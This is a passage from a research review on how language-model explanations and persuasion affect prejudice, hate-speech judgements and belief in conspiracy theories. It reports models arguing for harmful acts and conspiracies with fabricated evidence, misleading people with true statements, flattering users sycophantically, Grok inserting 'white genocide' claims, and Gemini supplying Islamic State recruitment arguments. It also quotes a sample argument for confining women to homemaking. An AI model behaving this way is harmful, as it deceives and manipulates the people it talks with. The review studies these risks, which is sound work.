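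This is good evidence for the part of Crandall and Eshleman's theory about fear of other people's disapproval. The evidence covers political positions that observers associate with prejudice, though some participants may have held them for other reasons. The experiments also leave out the manager's private struggle with his own standards. The college admissions experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner, with its shifting criteria, is more relevant to that struggle.

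It is hard to say how much citing a chatbot would protect a speaker. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a reason protects the speaker only if the audience believes it could have changed the speaker's mind. Citing a source that only intolerant people read may even backfire. Many people see chatbots as fairly neutral, so "I asked ChatGPT, and it said children need their mothers" might sound better than citing an obscure forum. But listeners who know that a chatbot will argue for either side on request have little reason to be impressed. The speaker can also repeat the argument without saying where it came from.

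### Learning that a prejudice is common

An explanation may weaken the suppression of prejudice. A reader of "Many believers hold that motherhood is a woman's sacred duty" learns something about believers' reasons, and also that many people hold the view. If people hide a prejudice partly because others disapprove, learning that others share it could make it easier to express.

Michelle Duguid and Melissa Thomas-Hunt tested a version of this idea in *Condoning stereotyping?* (2015). Some participants read that the vast majority of people stereotype others, and some read that few people do. The participants then rated groups on stereotypical traits, as Jarrett (2015) describes in *Why the message*. For women, these traits included being warm, family-oriented and less focused on a career, which is close to the homemaker claim. Participants who had read that stereotyping was common gave more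 stereotypical ratings.

That comparison doesn't show whether one message encouraged stereotyping or the other discouraged it. In another experiment, participants described a typical day in an older person's life, and one group read no message beforehand. Those who had read that stereotyping was common used more stereotypes than those who had read nothing, which suggests that the message encouraged stereotyping.

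Reading that stereotyping was common also affected how people treated others. Working professionals who had read this message were less willing to work with a woman who broke a stereotype by bargaining assertively for higher pay. In a competitive task, participants who had read it treated their opponents in more stereotypical ways. According to Jarrett, men negotiated more aggressively with women, and the women got worse deals.

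Duguid and Thomas-Hunt also tested the message that most people try to overcome their stereotypes. It did not have the same harmful effect, and Jarrett reports that men who read it judged the assertive woman more fairly than men who had read nothing. This fits the explanation that people were following what they took to be normal behaviour.

No direct replication seems to have appeared, which is a reason not to rely on the size of these effects. Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues (2017) found more encouraging results with a related method, a training programme that treats bias as a habit people can break. Two weeks later, participants were still more concerned about bias than a control group and had become more inclined to call biases wrong. Among a subsample recruited again two years later, those who had taken the training were more likely to object on a public forum to an essay endorsing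 racial stereotyping. The programme presented bias as something to resist, whereas Duguid and Thomas-Hunt's main message described only how common it is.

A model's explanation of sexism could easily resemble that main message. If it opens with "many people feel that" and omits that many others disagree, it may make the view seem more acceptable than it is. Adding accurate figures on how many people reject the view might help, but the experiments did not test that wording.

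### Judging people who do wrong

Arthur Miller, a social psychologist who thinks that situational explanations partly exonerate perpetrators, published three exploratory studies with Gordon and Buddie in 1999. Participants who explained a harmful act were more condoning toward the perpetrator than participants who formed an impression of the perpetrator without first explaining the act. This may be because most people automatically explain cruelty by assuming that the perpetrator is cruel, and stopping to write an explanation brings other causes to mind. The studies also found that people who read social-psychological explanations saw the researcher as more condoning, though the readers did not necessarily condone the harm themselves.

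*Account-giving for a corporate transgression influences moral judgment* (2003) reports later experiments about a company that relied on child labour. In the first, 324 students either explained the company's conduct or only read about it, and those who explained it condemned it less. In the second, 101 students wrote either a justification of the harm or a denial that the company had harmed its workers, and those who wrote justifications condoned the conduct more. In the third, 113 students wrote either an apology or a denial, and those who wrote apologies were more lenient.

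The result for apologies is surprising, because an apology admits that the company did wrong. The paper suggests that some kinds of writing make people think in more detail about the misdeed, which softens their judgement. If so, a student who writes an essay on why people believe the homemaker claim may become more lenient than one who has a chatbot write it, because the second student skips most of the thinking. Reading the chatbot's essay could also have an effect, but these experiments do not measure it.

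Child labour and violence are also poor stand-ins for prejudice, since nearly everyone already condemns them. Research on discrimination is more relevant, and it shows that the content of an explanation strongly affects moral judgments. In *Do theories of implicit race bias change moral judgments?*, Cameron, Payne and Knobe had 92 psychology students read about someone who believes in racial equality but sometimes treats Black people unfairly. One character was John, a white manager who unfairly denies promotions to Black employees. In one version, he is unaware that he dislikes Black people. In another, he knows about the dislike and disagrees with it, but has difficulty controlling its influence. A third version gives no explanation.

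Students held the manager less responsible when he was unaware of his dislike. When he knew about it but struggled to control it, they blamed him about as much as when they had no explanation. With only about 30 students per version, a small difference between those two could have gone unnoticed. Still, Pleasants identifies two grounds for excusing someone, ignorance and the difficulty of behaving well, and these students gave weight to the first and hardly any to the second.

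Two further sets of studies support the claim about awareness. *Consequences of attributing discrimination to implicit vs. explicit bias* reports four studies in which people held discriminators less accountable when the discrimination was attributed to implicit rather than explicit bias. *Does shared group membership shape judgments of accountability for gender-based discrimination* reports four more studies that found the same for gender-based discrimination, including among women, the group discriminated against.

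These results concern excuses, since nothing in the story suggested that John was right to treat people unfairly. But they mean that a language model can influence how much readers blame someone through the causes it mentions. If it says a man absorbed the homemaker belief without noticing, readers will probably judge him less harshly than if it presents the belief as his considered opinion.

### Taking the perpetrator's perspective

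Pleasants recommends imagining oneself in a wrongdoer's circumstances. Whether this makes people more forgiving depends on what they think the wrongdoer was trying to do. *An Intention-Based Account of Perspective-Taking* reports three studies in which taking a wrongdoer's perspective increased condemnation if people had first attributed malicious intentions to that person. Perspective-taking also made them more willing to punish the wrongdoer at a cost to themselves, but empathy did not make people more punitive. The theory behind the studies is that perspective-taking amplifies whatever intention people already attribute to the wrongdoer, so it should reduce condemnation when they think the wrongdoer meant well.

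Imagining the life of the man from the small town may therefore make readers more sympathetic if they think he wants what is best for children, and angrier if they think he wants to control his wife. The double standard that Si and colleagues found is more worrying because the explanation itself can suggest either motive. Models that assign blame differently to men and women could give readers different initial ideas of what each intended.

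Readers' loyalty to a group also affects how they respond. In *Stepping into Perpetrators' Shoes* (Li, Leidner and Fernandez-Campos, 2019), Americans read an invented news article about soldiers torturing civilians near the border between Afghanistan and Iran. Some read that the torturers were American and the victims Iranian, and others read the reverse. Among people who identified strongly with the United States, willingness to take the torturers' perspective averaged 5.02 on a nine-point scale when the torturers were American and 3.73 when they were Iranian. Their support for punishing the country responsible averaged 5.74 for American torturers and 6.98 for Iranian ones. People who identified weakly with the United States tended to show the opposite pattern, and supported punishment more when their own country was responsible.

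Li and colleagues found similar results among Israeli Jews in the context of the conflict with Syria. In a third experiment, they assigned people to take the perpetrators' perspective instead of measuring who did so on their own. This affected support for punishment, again depending on how strongly participants identified with their group, so the perspective-taking was at least partly a cause of the leniency.

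These experiments are about torture and war, but loyalty could plausibly have the same effect with prejudice. A churchgoer who reads why other churchgoers want women to stay at home has a motive to find their reasons acceptable, because criticism of them may feel like criticism of the church. An explanation of prejudice may be most likely to soften the judgment of readers who belong to the same group as the people it describes.

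Explanations can also be about the people who face prejudice. *Explanation and Intergroup Emotion* (Gill and Andreychik, 2007) examined people's explanations of why some groups have lower status, such as the view that Black Americans are poorer because of historical mistreatment. People who endorsed such external causes were particularly likely to feel guilty when they noticed prejudice in their own reactions. This finding is a correlation, and people who already care about prejudice may prefer these explanations. But it gives teachers some reason to explain why women do most of the childcare when they explain why some people think women should.

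### Model-written explanations of hate speech

Researchers have tested how text from language models affects readers in a narrower task, deciding whether a post is hateful. For *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), Wang, Hee and colleagues recruited 2,400 people in the United States to judge 100 tweets. Half of the tweets had been labeled hateful by most earlier annotators, and half had not. GPT-3 wrote explanations of why each tweet was hateful and why it was not, so at least one explanation for each tweet usually supported a wrong answer. Some explanations were short, and others went through the tweet step by step.

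The table gives the average rating, where 1 means not hateful and 5 means hateful.

| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled not hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short, for "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Short, for "not hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Short, both sides | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step by step, for "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step by step, for "not hateful" | 2.69 | 3.81 |
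| Step by step, both sides | 3.13 | 4.11 |

One-sided explanations moved ratings of hatefulness by up to half a point. The short denials, which are the closest thing in this study to the defences that Guo and colleagues collected, made hateful tweets seem 0.39 points less hateful, even though readers gave them only 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness. The step-by-step denials scored higher for persuasiveness, at 2.79, but lowered the hatefulness ratings by just 0.15, which could be chance. Readers also rated these longer denials as more sound than the short ones, which is at odds with Wang and colleagues' suggestion that they seemed convoluted and unsound. Persuasiveness ratings were therefore a poor guide to how much a text influenced readers.

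Showing both sides together left the averages almost unchanged, and Wang and colleagues recommend doing so for moderators. But the two step-by-step explanations were long, at 173 words on average. Of the 300 people who saw them, 69 did not scroll far enough to read everything, and anyone who stops early sees mainly the case that the tweet is hateful.

Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. This figure probably overstates the effect. Three people rated each tweet with a given explanation, and the tweet counted as misclassified if their majority verdict differed from that of three other people who saw no explanation. Two groups of three will sometimes disagree about a borderline tweet even without explanations, and the study had no second group without explanations to measure how often. Misclassifications also remained common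 when readers saw both short explanations, although the average ratings barely changed.

Experts may be more critical than crowdworkers. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they expected written explanations of abusive language to be. After the researchers spent up to an hour judging explanations from four open models, their ratings fell by 48% for usefulness and 64% for trustworthiness. They complained most often about faulty logic, and two noticed cultural bias in the explanations, such as stereotypes. Moderators who read such explanations could therefore pick up new prejudices from them.

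The survey covered a small group of experts with no comparison group, and the models were weak even for 2024. The experts also rejected 39% of the reference explanations that Di Bonaventura and colleagues had prepared from existing datasets, so their standards may have been high or the material poor. The survey didn't measure whether the explanations changed the experts' judgement of any post, and given the results for GPT-3's short denials, a reader's low opinion of an explanation is weak evidence that it had no influence.

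Readers can also miss the flaws in a convincing explanation. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which models argued for the second-best answer to each of 500 common-sense questions. People rated how convincing these answers were before and after reading the arguments. Their average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 out of 5 with GPT-4's arguments, but by only 0.06 with Claude's and 0.10 with GPT-3.5's. They gave GPT-4's arguments 4.68 for factual correctness. The questions had nothing to do with prejudice, but GPT-4 often selected evidence that favoured its answer, and a defence of the homemaker claim could cite real studies of children just as selectively.

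Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. Their better writing could influence readers more, but the direction would depend on the request. Aoyagui and colleagues found that newer models seldom call subtle sexism harmless when they are free to choose a side. A moderator who simply asks one to explain a post is therefore more likely to see sexism where there is none than to overlook it. Someone who asks for a defence of the post would be in roughly the same position as the people who read GPT-3's denials.

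### Effects on the reader's own prejudice

None of these experiments measured whether reading a model's explanation of a prejudice makes the reader more prejudiced. Wang and colleagues asked participants whether a tweet was hateful, and someone can decide that a remark about women is acceptable without thinking less of women. The chatbot trials did measure attitudes toward immigrants and transgender people, but the models argued against prejudice. Duguid and Thomas-Hunt came closer, because their participants' own stereotyping increased, but those participants had read a statement about how common stereotyping is, with no reasons for believing any stereotype.

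If explanations have such an effect, a single attitude scale could miss it. Readers who gain only a socially acceptable excuse for their prejudice would answer an anonymous questionnaire as they did before, and only what they were willing to say under their own names would change. Researchers would need to measure both anonymous answers and public statements. They would also need to record how prejudiced people were beforehand, since Crandall and Eshleman's theory implies that the change would occur mainly among readers who already had prejudices to hide.

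## How models that argue for harmful views change beliefs

Unlike a written defence of sexism, which a reader can put down, a model in conversation can answer the person's doubts and keep arguing. Such a conversation can only change anyone's mind if the model takes part, and safety training should make that less likely.

### Whether models try to persuade

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests models' willingness to argue for harmful views. It counts persuasion attempts, meaning text that appears intended to shape someone's beliefs or actions, whether or not it succeeds. Researchers can therefore find out whether a model would argue for murder without exposing anyone to the argument.

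The test has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts such as torture and mass murder. The tested model is instructed to persuade a user that a statement is right. The user is another model, usually GPT-4o, playing someone who rates the statement between 0 and 20 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A third model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade.

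GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 plainly harmful topics. When Kowal and colleagues changed the prompts so that the user asked for help with the same acts, GPT-4o refused every time. Its safety training apparently covered requests for help with acts such as murder much better than attempts to persuade someone to commit them.

GPT-4o also played the user and the judge in that test, so its quirks could have affected the count. To check the judge, three researchers labelled a sample of messages that excluded obvious refusals. The judge agreed with the majority label 84% of the time overall and 77% on the plainly harmful topics. Kowal and colleagues then reran the test with a second simulated user and four other judges. GPT-4o's rate of attempts on the plainly harmful topics ranged from 56% to 74%, so the exact figure is uncertain but the main finding holds. The instructions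 described the task as a research study on persuasion, which may have made models more compliant, but describing the model as an online debater or a political strategist instead made little difference.

Among the other models, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade on around 30% of the plainly harmful topics, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused nearly all of them. Newer models have since replaced all of these models. Kowal and colleagues reported their early results to the developers, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made almost none.

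That improvement was on plainly harmful acts, but most prejudiced claims would fit better among the controversial issues, where only Claude 3.5 Haiku, o3 and o4-mini ever refused. Many people sincerely believe the homemaker claim, and a developer may well want a model to be able to argue either side of it.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model's arguments for false beliefs persuade people. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory.

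All the participants were undecided about their theory, having rated it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). This made the effects of arguing for and against the theories comparable. If the model had argued for the theories with sceptics and against them with believers, any difference in effect might have come from differences between the two groups. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and a typical conversation lasted five to ten minutes.

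The first three studies used GPT-4o. The first used a version with nearly all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the model was allowed to invent evidence. The third study added a truth constraint, an instruction to argue using only accurate claims. The table gives the average change in belief, in points, and the share of the model's checkable claims for its assigned side that an automatic fact-checker rated false.

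| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when arguing for | Fall when arguing against | False claims, for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, with truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, with or without the standard safeguards. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the standard model backed the idea with fabricated evidence.

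On average, the model was about as good at promoting a theory as at debunking it. But in the first study, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promotion made many people think the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to more or less abandon it.

Participants in the first two studies also seemed to like the promoting model better. They rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as less adversarial, and said it gave them more new information. This may be because it agreed with a suspicion they already partly held. But Costello and colleagues report that the debunking model was rated better when they pooled all four studies and included only conversations in which the model followed its instructions. They do not explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear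 which model people prefer.

Participants' politics, religiosity, race and age did not reliably predict how much their beliefs changed. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, and frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

### True claims that mislead

The truth constraint cut the rise in belief by more than half and left debunking nearly as effective as before. The rise was smaller partly because, in about 15% of the conversations in which the model was told to promote the theory, it made no attempt to do so and often argued against the theory while presenting accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the model did argue for the theory but had only 64% of the standard model's effect.

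Costello and colleagues' figures suggest that these changes of side explain a little less than half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 points, although the researchers describe them as the main reason for it. Without the conversations that included a change of side, the average rise would have been nearly 8 points. The rest of the drop came from weaker arguments.

The third study used a separate sample, about 11 years younger on average than the second study's, so the comparison between the two is not randomised. Still, if the younger group were simply harder to persuade, debunking should also have become much less effective.

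The remaining rise is probably due to paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. In an example from the Attempt to Persuade Eval, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that airliners spray mind-control chemicals and mentioned the Manhattan Project and MKUltra, the CIA's secret research into mind control. Both were real and show that a government can keep a big secret, but they are not evidence of spraying. Gemini also made false claims, but a fact-checker going sentence by sentence would find little to correct in the part about these projects.

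Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, seems to account for much of the model's effect on beliefs even when it was free to lie. When standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, belief rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, almost the same as the rise across all of them. Some theories may be easier than others to support with true statements, so this comparison does not prove that the lies had no effect. But it suggests that removing false claims from an argument may not make it much less misleading.

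### Newer models

In the fourth study, 1,272 people each talked with one of four models that were then among the most advanced. The researchers left the developers' safety settings in place and again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which the researchers told the model to promote the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
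|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Three of the models raised belief in the theory more than GPT-4o had. GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. It had not been given a truth constraint, so OpenAI's training probably produced this behaviour.

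Of the three models that complied, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect. The models differ in many other ways, but this is another sign that a persuasive case for a falsehood does not need many false statements.

The result for Claude also limits what one can conclude from the Attempt to Persuade Eval. Claude Opus 4.1 had almost never tried to persuade people to commit plainly harmful acts, yet a later model in the same series promoted conspiracy theories nearly every time. Training a model to avoid inciting violence does not necessarily make it less likely to argue for false beliefs. Newer models have since superseded all four and may behave differently.

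### Corrections and public posts

For ethical reasons, participants in these studies who had heard the model argue for a conspiracy theory then read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They also talked again with GPT-4o, which was now instructed to refute each false claim from the first conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first study and 15.4 in the second, and ended up slightly lower than before the experiment. The participant whose belief in the theory about chemicals from planes had reached 99 finished at 10.

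The correction came within minutes, from a program that had the whole earlier conversation, after the researchers had admitted the deception. These conditions were close to ideal, and a propagandist would provide none of them. Since the correction was immediate, the studies also cannot show how long the belief would have lasted without it. A correction aimed at false claims has fewer claims to correct if the first model relied on paltering (misleading people with true statements).

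In the fourth study, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points, and increased the proportion who would share one opposing it by 22.2 points. When the models promoted the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was clearly different from zero.

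Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. Expressing prejudice can damage it too, so a model might make someone more prejudiced in private without much change in what they post. However, the study did not test whether mentioning the conversation with an AI would give people the social cover that Bursztyn and colleagues describe.

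### From conspiracy theories to prejudice

Some prejudices are conspiracy theories, such as the claim that a few Jewish families secretly control world events. The results probably apply fairly directly to that claim, at least for people who are unsure about it. Rabb and colleagues found that debunking such theories barely changed most participants' general opinion of Jews. If promotion works the same way, a model could spread an antisemitic theory without making most of its listeners much more hostile to Jews. Spreading the theory would still be harmful, and the few listeners who did become more hostile might matter most.

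The comparison is weaker for other prejudices. The homemaker claim, for example, is mainly a value judgment. A fact-checker can assess whether children do better with their mother at home, but not whether motherhood is a woman's highest duty. A truth constraint would therefore restrict only some of the arguments for the claim. A model could still call motherhood sacred, praise sacrifice and say that a family needs someone who puts it first, without making a false statement of fact.

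Evaluative arguments may also be less persuasive. Costello and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many relevant facts, or what look like facts, and an appeal to sacred duty supplies none. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. The deep canvassing conversations that Costello and colleagues tested reduced prejudice against undocumented immigrants by 0.12 standard deviations. In both cases the models argued against the harmful view, so the figures show that prejudice tends to be harder to reduce than belief in conspiracy theories, but they don't show how prejudice changes when a model encourages it.

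Another difference is that many prejudiced people, and many of their opponents, have already made up their minds. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk with chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. In an exploratory reading of the conversations, moderate, open-minded participants seemed to be the most easily convinced, while people with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. If this is right, a model that defends the homemaker claim would have little success with a committed feminist but might have more with a teenager who has never thought much about who should look after children.

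### A model that argued against feminism

Researchers have good reason to avoid making people more prejudiced, and some studies of persuasion avoid it by design. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the chatbots that discussed immigration argued only in immigrants' favour. Argyle and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 try to change Americans' positions on immigration. It would have had to argue for a more restrictive policy with some participants, but people can favour that without being prejudiced.

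*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) had 616 British adults rate whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Some participants then had a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which maintained either that feminism had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough. A third group spoke with GPT-4o without an assigned position, and a control group only recorded their own views.

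Many of the arguments for the belief that feminism has gone too far can also be used to defend sexism. This makes the belief informative for studying prejudice, although people can hold it without being prejudiced against women.

Compared with the control group, people who heard GPT-4o argue that feminism had gone too far moved 0.38 points towards that view, while those who heard it argue the opposite moved 0.96 points the other way. By this comparison, GPT-4o seems to have been less than half as persuasive against feminism as for it. But conversations in which it had no assigned position also moved people 0.37 points in favour of feminism, so someone who set up a chatbot to argue against feminism would first have to offset its usual influence. Compared with those conversations, the instruction to argue that feminism had gone too far made a difference of about 0.75 points, and the opposite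 instruction made a difference of about 0.6.

The transcripts help explain the smaller shift. When GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far, it hedged in 89% of conversations. It changed the subject to avoid an argument in 55%, compared with no more than 27% when it argued for more feminism. It also engaged with the reasons of people who disagreed with it only 24.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% when it argued for more feminism. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's training favours feminism, but acknowledge that there may simply be fewer good arguments that feminism has gone too far. They also asked the model only to maintain its position if it could, whereas Costello and colleagues had told theirs to make the strongest possible case.

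Participants found the model about equally persuasive whichever side it argued for, even though its effect on them depended on the side. As with GPT-3's explanations of hateful tweets, people were poor judges of how much a text had influenced them.

Frantzi and colleagues also suggest that people who already thought feminism had gone too far may have felt freer to admit it after the model agreed with them. Crandall and Eshleman's theory of prejudice would predict this. The experiment could not distinguish such admissions from real changes of mind. The effect was small either way, and it came from a single conversation with a model that OpenAI has since retired.

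### People who want agreement

A person who already holds a prejudice may want support for it, and language models tend to agree with their users or flatter them, a tendency called sycophancy. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok adjusted what they told users about immigration, vaccine safety and election integrity to fit the politics they could infer from the conversation, although the users never stated their ideology.

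In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people's opinions. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a model. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and made them more certain. Participants preferred these chatbots to ones that challenged them, and saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

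One-sided facts made users' attitudes more extreme. Validation, such as telling users how thoughtful they were, made the conversation more enjoyable but did not have this effect. This may explain why sycophancy did not predict how far opinions moved in the feminism experiment, where Frantzi and colleagues classified between 87% and 98% of GPT-4o's conversations as sycophantic, depending on the group. Sycophancy did predict how much people felt the model agreed with them. The researchers defined it mostly as saving the user's face and softening disagreement, so a conversation could count as sycophantic even if the facts in it contradicted the user's view. A man who believes the homemaker claim would probably be more affected by a list of studies selected to support it than by praise for his devotion to his family.

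Sycophancy can also affect how people treat one another. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that when people ask for personal advice, models endorse their actions 49% more often than other people do. In experiments about real conflicts from their own lives, participants became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person when the model was sycophantic. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), describes a related experiment with 804 people on invented dilemmas where most outsiders would say the user was wrong. Those participants also felt more in the right after reading a sycophantic reply.

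None of this research measured prejudice, but the findings could plausibly apply to it. Suppose a husband tells a chatbot that he thinks his wife is being selfish for wanting to go back to work. He has not asked for a defence of sexism, and a safety filter may not flag the message. A sycophantic reply could still leave him more certain that he is right and less willing to discuss it with her.

Sycophantic advice does not always have this effect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 situations taken from economics and the social sciences. The model flattered them and mostly offered considerations that supported the option they were leaning towards, but on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had not predicted this. A chatbot that favours the user's side may still mention something the user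 had not thought of. People may also have had less reason to resist opposing considerations in these decisions than they would when forming opinions about social groups.

Both findings can be true, because a conversation that is almost entirely one-sided should harden an opinion, while one that only somewhat favors one side may still broaden it. Which kind of conversation a prejudiced user gets probably depends on the model and on how the user phrases the question.

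### Covert and open persuasion

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. The claims were so out of place that users quickly noticed them. The episode raised the worry that a company could spread a prejudiced idea more subtly, by having its chatbot argue for the idea whenever it fit the conversation.

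Velez and colleagues tested this kind of covert persuasion with universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. They built a chatbot similar to popular ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it for four weeks. Over the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on basic income whenever it could do so naturally. The rest used the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

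Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the covert group, and 40% of that group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose usual conversations offered more openings heard more of the arguments and were no more persuaded. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

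The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because participants answered the questions straight after it, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among participants who had an opening for the topic in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was about 0.1 standard deviations, still less than a third of the open effect. That group was not randomly selected.

The subtle approach did not fully hide the persuasion either, as people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it.

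Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs and money. Attitudes to immigrants should be harder to change, and immigration came up in only 0.3% of conversations on their platform. Sexist views could be easier to bring up, because questions about childcare, marriage or going back to work give a chatbot natural occasions to suggest that mothers belong at home, without mentioning politics. The results for basic income suggest that a few such hints would do little to change anyone's mind.

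Open persuasion faces a different obstacle because people have to agree to take part. Researchers pay participants in experiments, but few people would otherwise spend ten minutes being told that they are wrong about women. Someone who wants to hear the case for a prejudice, however, raises the subject himself and can ask for as much detail as he likes. The closest situation in this research is a conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, which is likely to make people more certain of what they already believe rather than change their minds.

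### Use by extremist movements

Extremist movements could use chatbots to argue with thousands of people at once. Kowal and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the US Department of Homeland Security and a 2025 report by OpenAI that raise concerns about the use of generative AI for terrorist recruitment and disinformation. These concerns are weaker evidence than documented cases of chatbots recruiting people would be. Kowal and colleagues do cite actual cases of ordinary crime, including a tool called FraudGPT that helped scammers and the use of GPT-4o mini to spam about 80,000 websites.

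The spam case shows that cheap generated text can reach a great many places, which is one thing a propagandist needs. But recruitment usually requires someone to keep listening, whereas spam can be profitable even if almost everyone ignores it. Kowal and colleagues showed that a model could supply the arguments. When a simulated user objected that joining the Islamic State was wrong because violence only causes more suffering, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that peaceful methods might never be enough. Because the user was another program, the exchange shows what a recruiter could have obtained from the model, but not whether a person would have been convinced.

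## Safeguards in how models respond

A developer can train a model to refuse every request to recruit for the Islamic State, and hardly anyone with a good reason to ask will be worse off. Refusing to discuss prejudice would hinder more people with good reasons to ask. For example, a researcher who studies sexism might ask a model for the reasons behind the claim that a woman's highest duty is to be a homemaker and mother, but so might a husband who wants to win an argument about his wife's job. Both could use the same words, so the request alone doesn't show whether the user wants an explanation or a justification.

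### Four possible answers

The model could refuse:

> I can't help with arguments that limit people's roles because of their sex. I could tell you about the history of women's work instead.

It could describe the people who hold the belief and what may have led them to it:

> Many people who believe this grew up in places where nearly every mother stayed at home. Some belong to churches that teach it, and some are grateful to a mother who gave up her job for them. They often say that children need their mother at home. Many people with the same upbringing disagree.

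It could give the best case for the belief and then reply to it:

> The best case is that someone has to look after children, the work is hard, and a society that looks down on it will do it badly. Defenders add that pregnancy and nursing create a bond nobody else can replace. But if looking after children matters this much, it is a duty for fathers too. Even a unique bond would not make motherhood the highest duty of a woman who wants a different life.

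Or it could simply argue for the belief:

> An employer can replace a woman within a month, but her children never can. Women who put their families first are doing the most important work there is, and we should stop teaching girls to want something else.

The researcher learns nothing about the belief from the refusal. The husband gets no argument from it either, but he can easily find one elsewhere, and he could post a screenshot of the refusal as proof that people want to silence his side. Apart from that, copying the refusal is harmless because it contains nothing he could use.

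The description of believers gives the researcher some possible causes to investigate, such as upbringing, religious teaching and gratitude. The researcher needs to check these, since the model may be wrong about believers. The husband can get one usable argument by deleting "they often say that", which leaves "children need their mother at home". The other sentences are less useful to him, because the fact that a believer's neighbours all had mothers at home is no reason to agree with that believer. A model could therefore make such an answer harder to misuse by concentrating on causes and leaving out the believers' arguments, but anyone who wants to answer those arguments needs to know them.

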